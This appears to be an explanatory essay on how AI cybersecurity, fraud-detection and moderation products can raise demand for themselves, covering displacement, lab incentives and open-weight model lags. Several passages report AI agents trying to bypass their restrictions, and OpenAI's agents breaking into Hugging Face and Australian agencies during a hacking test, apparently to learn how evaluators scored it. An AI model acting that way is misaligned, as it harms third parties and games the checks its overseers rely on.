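# How AI products for security, fraud detection and content moderation can create their own demand

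## How a protective product can raise the demand for itself

People buy a protective product because somebody else may try to harm them. Such products include spam filters, fraud scores for card payments, identity checks, antivirus programs and the classifiers that social platforms use to find abusive posts. Many of them now run on artificial intelligence (AI). A fraudster who meets a fraud filter may give up, try another method or look for a victim without a filter. Using the product therefore changes the danger it protects against, which can make more people want it.

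Demand for a protective product is self-sustaining when use of the product, or of its maker's technology, increases that demand. The term describes only where the demand comes from. A product with self-sustaining demand can still greatly benefit its buyers and everyone else, and its seller may not have intended to create demand this way.

### Four routes

The most familiar route is adaptation, in which attackers change their methods in response to a defence. Suppose a platform blocks posts that contain certain phrases. Spammers start to misspell the phrases, the platform buys a classifier that recognises misspellings, and the spammers then have a language model word every message differently. Each purchase makes sense at the time but gives the spammers a reason to change again. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) formally models a version of this in which an attacker and a defender each decide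 how much to spend on AI. The attacker's AI works partly by eroding the defender's tools. This erosion is worth more when there is more defence to erode, so extra defence raises the attacker's return on extra AI. But much depends on the kind of defence. In the model presented in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), faster repair after a break-in lowers the attacker's incentive to invest.

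Attackers can also keep their methods and change their victims. This is one form of displacement, in which crime moves to another place, time, target, method or offence when something blocks one opportunity. If one bank starts holding suspicious transfers for a day, a fraudster can target customers of a bank that does not, which gives the second bank more reason to buy the same system. Collett-Schmitt's *Alarming Behavior* describes how a burglar alarm with a sign outside lowers the risk for its owner and raises it for homes without one.

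Third, a maker can raise demand for its protective products when its technology also helps attackers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found in testing that its Mythos Preview model could identify and then exploit previously unknown software flaws, according to Techdirt's *AI And Cybersecurity* (2026). Anthropic also sells Claude Security, which examines customers' code for flaws and helps write fixes. In its October 2026 filing with the US securities regulator, the company lists cybersecurity as a near-term opportunity and cautions that a model's ability to find weaknesses can also be used to exploit them, according to EconoTimes's *AI Firms Build Cybersecurity Businesses as Model Risks Grow* (2026).

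AI can also create demand for protection without any criminal involved, because the AI system itself has to be guarded. After a run of incidents in which AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had tried to bypass their restrictions, Bomey and Sabin (2026), in *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI*, found executives and researchers recommending more AI to monitor the AI. The market analyst Brad Gastwirth wrote that running security agents beside ordinary ones creates "another inference workload that did not previously exist" (inference is the computing work of running a model). *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) gives a formula for a firm's best response to such risk. For each unit of AI it deploys, the firm should spend √(λθ) − 1 units on defence, where λ is the size of the loss from a breach and θ is the capability of the AI. This comes to one unit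 when λθ is 4 and two when it is 9. When λθ is below 1, the firm should spend nothing on this kind of defence. So in this model, a more capable product requires more spending on security, even from a buyer who makes no mistakes.

Finally, the maker can change what buyers believe about the danger without changing the danger itself. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, warned of a "limited window" in which to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals and companies. Both companies have security products or programmes, which gives them an interest in the warning but has no bearing on whether it is true. Makers can influence buyers' beliefs in this way because buyers can seldom check the danger for themselves. A firm that suffers no break-in after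 it installs a new tool cannot easily tell whether the tool worked or nobody tried.

### A worked example

A protective product can reduce crime while strengthening the case for buying it. Suppose 100 attacks succeed each year, 50 of them against a group of firms that then buys a filter. The filter stops 80% of attacks, so it blocks 40 of the 50. If attackers abandon 16 of those 40 and redirect the other 24 to firms without the filter, where they succeed, the total number of successful attacks falls from 100 to 84, but the number against firms without the filter rises from 50 to 74.

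| Successful attacks a year | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Firms that buy it | 50 | 10 |
| Firms that do not | 50 | 74 |
| All firms | 100 | 84 |

The total number of attacks falls by 16%, but unprotected firms suffer 48% more than before. The filter is now more useful to them, because it would spare them about 59 attacks a year instead of 40. A seller could truthfully advertise an 80% reduction in attacks on customers, but 24 of the 40 attacks those customers escaped hit other firms instead. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the buyer and the seller.

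The displacement loop ends once every firm owns the filter, because blocked attackers have no unprotected firms left to turn to. With the same numbers, successful attacks then drop to 20 if all the blocked attackers give up, or to about 38 if 60% of them try a new firm after every failure. A loop driven by adaptation need not end this way, because attackers may keep finding new methods.

Shavell (1991), in *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft*, worked out the general logic with burglars and households. A household chooses a level of precaution x to minimise p·s(x) + x, where p is the probability that a thief enters and s(x) is the amount the thief then takes. If thieves cannot see the precaution, as with a safe, the household cannot influence p, and it spends until −p·s′(x) = 1, at which point the last dollar of precaution saves one dollar of loss. Visible precautions, such as iron bars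 on the windows, add a second benefit to the left-hand side, because a thief who sees them may pick another house. Shavell calls this the diversion effect, and it pushes spending on visible precautions above spending on hidden ones. Hui-Wen and Png (1994), in *Private Security*, complete the feedback loop with a model in which one potential victim's extra security leads the others to spend more too. They also find that security is more likely to divert crime than to deter it when the property is valuable or when criminals can easily find other victims. Both conditions seem to fit online fraud well.

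The extra spending is not necessarily wasteful. If all households raised their precautions together, they could not divert thieves to their neighbours, but theft would be less profitable and therefore less common. A household acting alone ignores that deterrent effect. Shavell found that people may buy more visible protection than they would jointly agree on if diversion is the larger effect, or less if deterrence is.

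The table also treats every attack as equally harmful, although some victims lose more than others. *"Eggshell" Victims, Private Precautions, and the Societal Benefits of Shifting Crime* argues that the people whom crime would hurt most tend to take the most precautions, so moving crime away from them can benefit society. This may not hold in cybersecurity. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) contrasts leading technical companies, which take heavy security spending for granted, with "trailing-edge" organisations that lag behind. A firm may go without a filter because it has little to lose, or because it is a small clinic that cannot afford one. In the example, total harm rises despite the drop in attacks if an attack on an unprotected firm does more than about 1.7 times the damage of an attack on a protected one (40 divided by 24).

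Three questions are therefore separate: whether attackers respond to protection, whether total harm rises or falls, and whether the sellers are at fault. In the example, attackers do respond, total harm probably falls, and the seller is not at fault because it only sold a filter that works.

### Older versions of the idea

The suspicion that supply creates its own demand is much older than AI. *The Dependence Effect* (Galbraith, 1958) applied it to the whole consumer economy, arguing that one "cannot defend production as satisfying wants if that production creates the wants." Galbraith used the term "dependence effect" for the way wants come to depend on the process that satisfies them. This can happen passively, when people want what their neighbours have bought, or actively, through advertising. Galbraith illustrated the problem with a humanitarian who raises money for hospital beds and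 fails to notice that the town doctor is knocking over pedestrians with a car to keep the beds full.

Galbraith's image of a doctor who knocks down pedestrians to keep hospital beds full fits security products better than it fits breakfast cereal, because a pedestrian with a broken leg needs the bed, whoever was driving. Galbraith concluded that manufactured wants cannot be very urgent. The economist Friedrich Hayek replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961) that this does not follow. For protective products at least, he seems right, since a need can be real even if the product helped to cause it. Only products that raise demand by changing buyers' beliefs resemble the advertising Galbraith described. In the other cases, the danger is real by the time the customer pays.

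Health economists have a narrower concept, supplier-induced demand. *Physician-Induced Demand* (Johnson, 2014) traces it to work by Evans in 1974 and adopts McGuire's definition, under which a physician induces demand by influencing what a patient wants "against the physician's interpretation of the best interests of the patient". Doctors can do this because they know more than their patients about which treatment the patients need. Buyers of security software are often in the same position as those patients. But the definition is hard to meet because it depends on what the supplier believes. It excludes a vendor who oversells a threat in good faith, and one whose filter merely diverts thieves to other targets.

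The criminologist Nils Christie applied the argument to punishment. *Crime Control as Industry* describes a business in a privileged position, because its raw material, crime, "seems to be in endless supply" and its customers never feel safe enough. Christie observes that few people in any industry ever say it is the right size. Christie also argues that acts become crimes only when people give them that meaning, so the system partly produces the raw material it processes. Content moderation is similar, since a platform's rules determine which posts count as violations. Christie did not think growth was inevitable. The later *A Suitable Amount of Crime* (2004) compares the United States, which had 702 prisoners per 100,000 inhabitants, with Canada, which had 116, to show that countries can choose how many people they imprison.

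### The counterfactual test

To find out whether a product has raised the demand for itself, one has to compare what happened with what would have happened had nobody built or deployed it. Comparing with the previous year is a poor substitute. Suppose that a new fraud filter comes out, its sales double, and successful frauds rise from 100 to 120. The filter prevented 30 frauds if the number would otherwise have reached 150, but it may have caused 20 if the number would have stayed at 100, and the sales figures are the same in both cases.

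Rising sales have too many other possible causes to show that a product created its own demand. Criminals may have become more numerous, firms may have more data worth stealing, a regulator may have made the product compulsory, or its price may have dropped. The state may also have provided less protection. *Private and Public Security* uses the uneven police cuts in England and Wales between 2009 and 2019 to study how private security responds when there are fewer officers.

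Counts of attacks are hardly better, because detection tools record attempts that nobody noticed before. Christie gives an example of recorded crime changing independently of conduct. While the number of criminal cases that the Norwegian police investigated rose about tenfold, cases of libel and slander fell from 1,103 to 745. Christie attributes the fall to Norwegians caring less about honour and no longer going to the police over it, rather than to their becoming kinder.

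Research in medicine shows that a plausible test for induced demand can be badly wrong. Early studies found more surgery in areas with more surgeons and took this as a sign that surgeons were inducing demand. *Physician-Induced Demand for Childbirths* (Dranove and Wehner, 1994) applied the same statistical method to the number of births, which doctors can hardly increase, and got the implausible result that obstetricians were inducing births too. One fault was that the method did not properly account for patients who travel to another area for care.

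Better studies look for an outside shock or a comparison group. *Physician Financial Incentives and Cesarean Section Delivery* (Gruber and Owings, 1996) used the 13.5% fall in American fertility between 1970 and 1982, which cut obstetricians' business for reasons unconnected with how they treated patients. The obstetricians shifted towards caesarean sections, which paid more, though Johnson calls the effect modest. *Physicians Treating Physicians* (Johnson and Rehavi, 2016) compared mothers who were doctors with similar mothers who were not, and found the doctors about 10% less likely to have a caesarean. Other mothers also had more caesareans in hospitals that profited from them than in hospitals that did not, while the rate among doctors was the same in both. This second pattern makes the study persuasive, because a difference in taste between doctors and other people would not produce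 it. A similar study of security products might compare what firms with and without expert staff buy from the same vendors.

Testing whether an AI security product creates its own demand means comparing the real world with an imagined one, and the hard part is often deciding what to remove from the imagined world. To test whether other organisations' filters divert attacks to a customer, we remove those filters. To test whether a company's AI model equipped attackers, we remove the model, but we must also consider whether a competitor would have released something similar a few months later.

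Four views of AI security, fraud detection and content moderation differ largely over how much of the threat would exist without AI companies. The first is that AI companies create much of the threat they sell protection against. The second is that attackers would come anyway, and that defenders with good tools can gain ground on them. The third is that nobody in particular is to blame, because the contest gives each side a reason to match the other's spending. The fourth is that demand grows because sellers exaggerate the danger.

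## The view that AI companies create the threat they sell protection against

Some of the people who state this view most bluntly expect AI companies to profit. Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) write that "the labs are creating the disease, and selling the vaccine" in *Cybersecurity Monday*, a newsletter article from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on chips and AI to investors. They mean frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They forecast that these labs will earn more than $50 billion from cyber defence in 2027. They reason that AI has given attackers new methods, that the last line of defence against those methods is also AI, and that large companies will buy it from the labs.

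Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar charge against a competitor in April 2026. Anthropic had just announced a model that it considered too good at hacking to release to the public, and was offering it to selected organisations for defence. Altman likened this to telling people that you have built a bomb and then selling them a bomb shelter. If the comparison is fair, it also applies to OpenAI. Security firms were using its restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber model through a vetting scheme that same month, according to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026).

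### The Mythos launch

Gizmodo reported that Anthropic decided against a general release of its model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of a large increase in capabilities. Anthropic gave this reason in the model's system card, a document that describes a model's abilities and risks. It gave a limited set of partners access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything comparable.

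The software developer Daniel Stenberg called the launch an "amazingly successful marketing stunt". His complaint conflicts with Altman's, because if Mythos was mostly a stunt, Anthropic had not created much of a threat. The view that labs create the danger they protect against depends on the danger being real, so whether Anthropic exaggerated it is a separate dispute.

Fortune (2026) raised another concern, that Anthropic's decision gave one company unusual power. Organisations outside Glasswing knew that a dangerous model existed but could not try it on their own systems. Anthropic did not restrict models of this class for long. In June it made another, Claude Fable 5, generally available, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

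### A growing line of business

OpenAI now treats security as one of its most promising markets. In November it released GPT-6 Cyber, its fourth security model of 2026, and its new chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic, comes from the security software industry, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). OpenAI has also advertised for a sales leader responsible for "building and scaling OpenAI's cybersecurity business" (*GTM Cyber Security Leader*). Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, expects security to become a "huge business" for the company within two years, according to an Economist report cited by EconoTimes. Friar and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have since told an interviewer that security will be a bigger opportunity than coding, according to a Chinese news report, 格隆汇's *OpenAI总裁：网络安全业务的规模可能超过编程业务* (2026). The Information has questioned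 how clear the company's plan is, in an article titled *OpenAI’s Roadmap To Making Cyber Bigger Than Coding Remains Blurry*.

OpenAI sells these products under the name Daybreak. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes how approved security firms and consultancies, including CrowdStrike, Cisco and Accenture, build the company's models into their own products and services. Their customers get the results but no direct access to the models. On its sales page, *Daybreak*, OpenAI invites buyers to "turn defense into a continuous loop". The software lists a company's systems, looks for flaws, tests whether they are real, assigns someone to fix them, checks the repair and starts again. This makes technical sense because software keeps changing, but it also means that customers have to keep buying the service.

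OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to Daybreak over six months for local governments, community banks, non-profits and others. Many of these organisations could not otherwise afford such tools, but any that come to rely on it may have to pay for it when the subsidy ends.

The labs are partly selling an exemption from their own restrictions. Security researchers often have to attack a system to test it, so the limits that stop a general model from helping criminals also hinder researchers. Shao reports that OpenAI trains its Cyber models to refuse fewer requests for this kind of work and offers GPT-6 Cyber only to approved customers. Google gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual cyber guardrails. As general models become more dangerous, they need tighter restrictions, which makes an exemption more valuable.

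Anthropic offers Claude Security to all security teams and plans to give more trusted customers access to Claude Mythos 5, according to its *Defense at the pace threats now demand*. Its October 2026 securities filing names cybersecurity as an opportunity and warns that its models can help attackers, which are the two halves of the SemiAnalysis argument. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list risks in these filings partly to protect themselves if investors later sue, so the warnings are little evidence of how likely the harm is, though they do show that Anthropic knows about the problem.

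The forecast of $50 billion looks high. Shao cites an estimate by Gartner, a market research firm, that worldwide spending on AI cybersecurity from all sellers will reach $51.3 billion in 2026, up from $25.9 billion in 2025. If spending doubles again in 2027, the frontier labs would need about half of it to reach $50 billion. Anthropic's revenue from all its products was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. At that pace, $50 billion is about three-quarters of the company's annual revenue.

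Nanos and colleagues support their forecast with news of several contracts worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars each. Reaching $50 billion would take 500 contracts at $100 million a year each. The news also came from the labs' investor relations teams, whose job is to attract investors. Still, the argument does not depend on the exact figure, since even a $5 billion business would give the labs a financial interest in other people's fear of attack.

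### The August letter

OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, the open letter of August 2026 that warned of a "limited window", is the clearest case of AI companies and security vendors promoting cyber defence together. Its signatories ask every organisation to treat cyber defence as urgently as an incident already under way. They ask security companies to keep testing their defences against the latest AI, and governments to pay for the protection of essential services that lack staff or money. They ask AI companies to provide model access, funding, training and tools for monitoring AI agents.

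Some of this advice, such as tightening access controls and fixing old misconfigurations, would help even organizations that buy nothing from a lab. The signatories predict more attacks because models "around the world" are becoming more capable, but they do not ask AI companies to delay or withhold any model. Someone who holds the view in this section would see that omission as evidence for it.

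Of the 128 organisations that signed at launch, about 43 are mainly security firms, judging by their names. Other signatories, including Microsoft, Google, Cisco and IBM, sell security alongside other products. OpenAI had named 16 Daybreak partners 17 days earlier, and 14 of them signed.

Buyers signed as well, including banks and insurers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026). By early September there were more than 150 signatories, including Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own agents had attacked in July, according to TechInformed. Banks have to pay for security, so they have less reason than a vendor to raise a false alarm. Their signatures are better evidence that the danger is real, but they don't show who caused it.

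### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their hacking abilities. The independent evaluator METR, in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluators scored the test. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes the hack as inadvertent and reports that, the day before publishing the open letter, OpenAI admitted it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack.

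OpenAI's models also broke into four Australian agencies, according to *OpenAI's CFO says firms using Chinese AI models are risking security* (Constantin, 2026). The same article reports a speech in which Friar, OpenAI's CFO, warned that businesses that use cheap Chinese models are putting their security at risk.

In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman called the Hugging Face incident a "watershed moment for cybersecurity" because it gave a glimpse of what ordinary attackers would soon be able to do, and urged organisations to improve their defences with "unprecedented speed". Brockman, the president of a company that sells cyber defence, was using an accident caused by the company's own product as a reason for others to strengthen their defences. Gizmodo's *The Solution to AI Doing Bad Cybercrimes Is Even More AI* mocked the warning but conceded that it might be right.

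### The argument in steps

The view rests on four premises:

1. The labs' models make attacks easier or more common.
2. When attacks become easier or more common, organisations spend more on protection.
3. The labs sell that protection.
4. The threat would be smaller if the labs had not built their models.

If all four claims are true, the labs have created some of the demand for their own security products. The second and third are hard to dispute. There is good evidence for the first, but less than the headlines suggest. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) acknowledges that attackers are using the same AI capabilities as defenders to "scale attacks", but does not identify whose models the attackers use.

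Nanos and colleagues begin with a long list of recent incidents, many of which have no clear connection to AI attacks. One is the theft of more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. EconoTimes reports that the FBI blamed North Korea and that Binance's disclosures do not link the theft to AI. Other incidents are outages that followed hurried or faulty upgrades. The analysts count these outages as part of the problem and write that so far "the cure has been worse than the disease". If companies have to rush out repairs for flaws that AI finds, and those repairs break things, AI can do damage and create work for security firms without an attacker.

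The fourth premise is the weakest, and its truth depends largely on whether we imagine the world without one lab or without all of them. If only Anthropic were missing, the threat would probably be much the same within months. When Anthropic announced Mythos, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security told Fortune that it would be naive to think others could not match Mythos's results very soon, if they had not already. Reports of a similar OpenAI product appeared two days after the announcement.

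Something similar happened in cryptography. Nanos and colleagues predicted that AI-discovered weaknesses in encryption would set off a risky rush to replace it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They withheld their methods and said the public faced no immediate threat. Each company would have made its discovery even if the other had not existed.

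The premise is much more plausible for the frontier labs as a group. Without any of them, attackers would have to wait for someone else to develop equally capable models, which might take years. Other developers would probably progress more slowly too, because they can use distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic tries to prevent distillation, and Nanos and colleagues argue that its efforts have made targets of the smaller companies that run AI models for others. That would be displacement caused by a lab's own defences.

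The harm a lab causes also depends on how soon a competitor would have released a similar model. Suppose a lab releases a model that leads to ten extra break-ins a month, and a competitor would otherwise have released an equally capable one six months later. The first lab has then caused 60 break-ins. Those after the sixth month would have happened anyway, but the lab can keep selling protection against them for years. A lab's security revenue is therefore a poor measure of the harm it has caused, even if every customer needs the product.

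The fourth premise is strongest where a lab's own agents are the attackers. Without OpenAI's test, its agents would not have broken into Hugging Face in July. A lab's responsibility is therefore clearest in accidents like this one. It is much harder to say how many of the attacks that criminals carry out with AI would have happened without the labs.

### Causing a threat, profiting from it and intending it

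The comparison to a disease and a vaccine can suggest that the labs cause the threat, that they profit from it, or that they want it. A security vendor that makes no frontier model can profit from AI attacks without causing them. OpenAI caused the break-in at Hugging Face but may well have lost more than it gained, since the incident embarrassed the company and California has sued over it.

There is no good evidence that any lab wants more attacks. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back when it could have sold it widely, and the attack on Hugging Face by AI agents was not part of a plan to increase sales. There is better evidence that the labs know their technology can do harm. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* acknowledges that AI can help malicious actors and create new risks when systems "act beyond their intended boundaries". A company that knows this and releases a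 model anyway may be reckless, or it may have good reason to think the model will prevent more harm than it causes.

The view is most convincing when it concerns incentives. Suppose a rise in attacks would cost a lab $100 million in lost business and legal bills. A lab that sells no security products should be willing to spend up to $100 million to prevent it. If a lab would also earn $60 million in profit from security products because of the rise, preventing it is worth only $40 million to that lab. Even if its managers don't want any attacks to happen, they have less reason to pay for stronger safeguards or a slower release.

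## The view that attackers would come anyway and defenders can gain ground

People who defend the labs usually make two claims. The first is that if one company held back, attackers would get capable AI elsewhere, so that company adds little to the danger. The second is that AI helps defenders more than attackers, at least in the long run, so selling it for defence makes everyone safer. Each claim needs its own evidence, since either could be true without the other.

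### Who else would supply the attackers

In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, the security researcher Joshua Saxe (2026) argues that attacks would happen anyway because attackers already have open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately. They can remove the safety training and retrain the models for hacking, unmonitored. A lab that keeps a closed model on its own servers can spot criminals and cut them off, so Saxe expects attackers to avoid relying on closed models. Restricting those models would then mostly hurt defenders. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) reports that Hugging Face had this problem while analysing an attack. Commercial models refused to examine the live attack material, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines.

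The claim depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models on 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. Across its tests, AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. The research group Epoch AI found a similar lag of six to seven months using its own index (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*).

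A model that is only months behind can still be much less capable. Also in July, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for leading US models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The tests included a benchmark of whether a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). But the gap offered only brief protection, because in November Moonshot published the weights of a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performs about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three simulated networks, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

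AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately reduced that model's capacity for attack because of fears about AI-powered hacking. So rivals can choose restraint, and a lab should not treat their behaviour as fixed. Even after the reduction, AISI found that K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model at the level of Mythos 5.

Closed rivals were even quicker. AISI published results for a second developer's model on 30 April 2026, the same month Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The second model scored 71.4% on expert tasks and Mythos 68.6%, according to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026). AISI suggested that hacking skill may be a by-product of general progress in reasoning and coding, in which case a lab can build a model that hacks well without trying to. Governments are another source of such models. CSIS's *Making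 AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments expect China to have comparable models within a year, if it does not have them already.

Saxe's prediction that attackers will avoid commercial models is less convincing. A November 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office describes a low-skilled attacker who used several commercial AI services to launch a widespread attack in February of that year. The attacker used stolen credentials to get into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. An open-weight model would probably have been enough for this, so the case is better evidence that criminals use commercial services than that they need them.

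The attacker's skill matters too. In the experiments in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, a model without expert help found none of nine flaws, while one with a carefully built scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions) found all nine. The paper argues that restricting the best models is not enough, even if the average criminal cannot build a scaffold, because states and organised gangs can, and everyone else can copy one once somebody publishes it.

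### What a few months are worth

A lab that withholds a model may delay attackers for longer than it takes a comparable model to come out. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* distinguishes the lag between release dates from the time attackers need to switch to a substitute, and both from the time before anyone carries out an attack or installs a defence. If an open-weight model catches up after five months and a gang needs three more to build tools around it, the gang is eight months behind. Withholding also delays every defender who is not an approved user.

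The best evidence on the value of early access is *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), a study of Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Mosk compared large US technology firms in the scheme with Chinese and Russian firms outside it. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to the others and fixed reported flaws as fast as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds.

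Much of that fall reflects the larger number of disclosed flaws. If a firm discloses 200 flaws instead of 100 and attackers exploit six either way, the share halves. Mosk found that the number exploited did not change. Early access therefore exposed many more flaws without giving attackers more to use, which is a real achievement, but the study does not show fewer attacks. Any reduction in attacks might come later, when attackers get models that would have found the same flaws.

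Displacement probably helped firms outside the scheme as well, because here it moved people who report flaws. Independent researchers who sell their discoveries reported about half as many flaws in the Glasswing firms' code and more in other companies' code.

None of this excuses the labs as a group. Suppose three of them release similar models in the same month, and criminals use the models for 300 break-ins. If any one lab had held back, the criminals would have used the other two models and committed the same number of break-ins. Each lab can truthfully say that its own release made no difference, even though the three releases together caused up to 300 break-ins.

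A steady lag is also consistent with two explanations. Open-weight developers may be distilling the leaders' models, in which case a lab that speeds up the frontier also helps attackers catch up sooner. Or all developers may be drawing on the same research and hardware, in which case one lab's pace matters much less.

### The defender's window

OpenAI's October 2026 blueprint defines the "defender's window" as a brief period, before attackers catch up, in which AI can give defenders "a meaningful but potentially temporary advantage". A lab first gives its strongest model to trusted defenders, who search their own systems for flaws and fix those they find. If they finish before attackers can download an equally strong model, the flaws that model could detect will already be fixed.

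OpenAI's *Defense Factory*, a guide to running such repairs continuously, says defenders have the advantage because they can give AI agents direct access to their own code and can use frontier models before attackers have open-weight equivalents. A diagram shows the window as the gap between the defences an organisation has in place and the abilities that are widely available. On this definition, an organisation with an excellent model but a long list of unrepaired flaws has no window. OpenAI states that the diagram's curves are illustrative, not measured.

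The window also has to reopen with each new frontier model. The next one will find flaws that the current one misses, and an open-weight model of similar strength will follow some months later, so defenders will need the new model before attackers get its equivalent. Customers may still end up safer than they started, but even on OpenAI's account, demand for the product is partly self-sustaining, because progress in AI keeps creating reasons to buy more of it.

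### Why cheaper searching might favour defence

An attacker has to find a flaw, write a program that exploits it and get in without being caught. A defender has to find the flaw, confirm that it is real, write a fix, check that the fix breaks nothing else and install it. AI makes most of these steps cheaper for both sides, so the economic case for defence depends on how their savings compare.

Defenders' most important advantage is owning the software. A software maker can read its own code and search it for flaws before release, while an outsider often has only the finished program. A single fix also stops every attacker from using the flaw, wherever customers install it. Saxe adds that defenders outnumber attackers and have more computing power, and that skilled attackers have less to gain from better tools because they could already break into almost any organisation.

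A simple formula shows how reliably defenders need to repair flaws. Suppose a program has N flaws, an attacker can find each one with probability a, and the defender repairs each one in time with probability d. If discovery and repair are independent, the attacker is left with N × a × (1 − d) usable flaws on average. The example below uses invented numbers for a program with 100 flaws.

| | Attacker finds (a) | Defender repairs in time (d) | Usable flaws |
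|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10% | 20% | 8 |
| With AI, fast repair | 30% | 80% | 6 |
| With AI, slower repair | 30% | 60% | 12 |

In this example, AI triples the attacker's success rate, and the defender must repair at least 73% of the flaws in time to be no worse off than before. The assumption that the two sides find flaws independently is probably too pessimistic. If both use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, so the defender's repairs will remove the ones the attacker was most likely to find.

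The surest way to help defenders is to reduce N, the number of flaws that software has to begin with. Brockman writes that OpenAI is training models to write more secure code, and he expects AI to make formal verification practical. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a certain property, such as never letting one user read another's files. If these methods worked widely, they would remove some of the need for products that look for flaws afterwards.

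Another argument for defence, made by Maschmeyer (2026) in *Deception and Detection*, is that attacking requires creative deception, which AI models do badly, while defence relies on recognising patterns, which they do well. The claim about attacking has since become less convincing. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face combined previously unknown flaws with leaked credentials, and no person planned the attack.

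*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) describes competitions in which AI agents attacked opponents' machines while defending their own. When a defence counted as successful only if the machine's services kept running, there was no statistically significant difference between attackers' and defenders' success rates. This is some evidence against a large advantage for attackers, but the test could easily have missed a moderate one, and the agents were a year older than today's.

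### Who benefits first

Even people who are hopeful about defence often expect attackers to gain first. Schneier, Adkins and Evron (2025), in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*, warn that AI could give average criminals access to rare expertise faster than defenders can respond. They sketch four overlapping phases of defence. In the first, AI makes individual researchers more productive. In the second, the researchers' tools become products that any company can run routinely. In the third, software makers look for flaws as part of development and fix them before release. In the fourth, organisations repair the software they run without waiting for its maker, which raises the question of who is liable if a repair goes wrong.

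The paper presents all of this as speculation. A year later, products such as Daybreak and Claude Security fit the second phase well, and OpenAI says it uses its own models to check code before deployment, as in the third. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) also expects attackers to benefit in the near term and sees long-term potential for defence. OpenAI instead describes a window in which defenders lead now but may lose that lead later. Both accounts can be true if they describe different organisations, with a few well-equipped firms ahead of the attackers and most others behind.

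### Finding flaws is faster than repairing them

The main objection to this optimism is that AI speeds up finding flaws more than repairing them. Security experts Kevin Mandia, Morgan Adamski and Alex Stamos said in March 2026 that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them (Otto, 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*). In the formula, d covers both finding a flaw and repairing it in time. A defender who finds 90% of flaws and repairs half of those in time has a d of 45%, which leaves the attacker with 16 or 17 usable flaws.

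Brockman's example of fast repair is a personal website, where ChatGPT found 13 security issues in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour. But this was a simple site with one owner, who could let an agent change the settings and even move the site to another host. A hospital cannot do that with software that runs its equipment. Even OpenAI, which has some of the best models in the world, put more than 250 people on a recent security sprint.

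*Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) explains why the difference may persist. Attackers can use an unreliable AI because they need only one success and lose little when an attempt fails. Defenders have to guard everything, a faulty repair can take down the system, and false alarms take up their time. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) points out that a cheaper model may lower the cost of producing suspected flaws while raising the cost of dealing with false ones.

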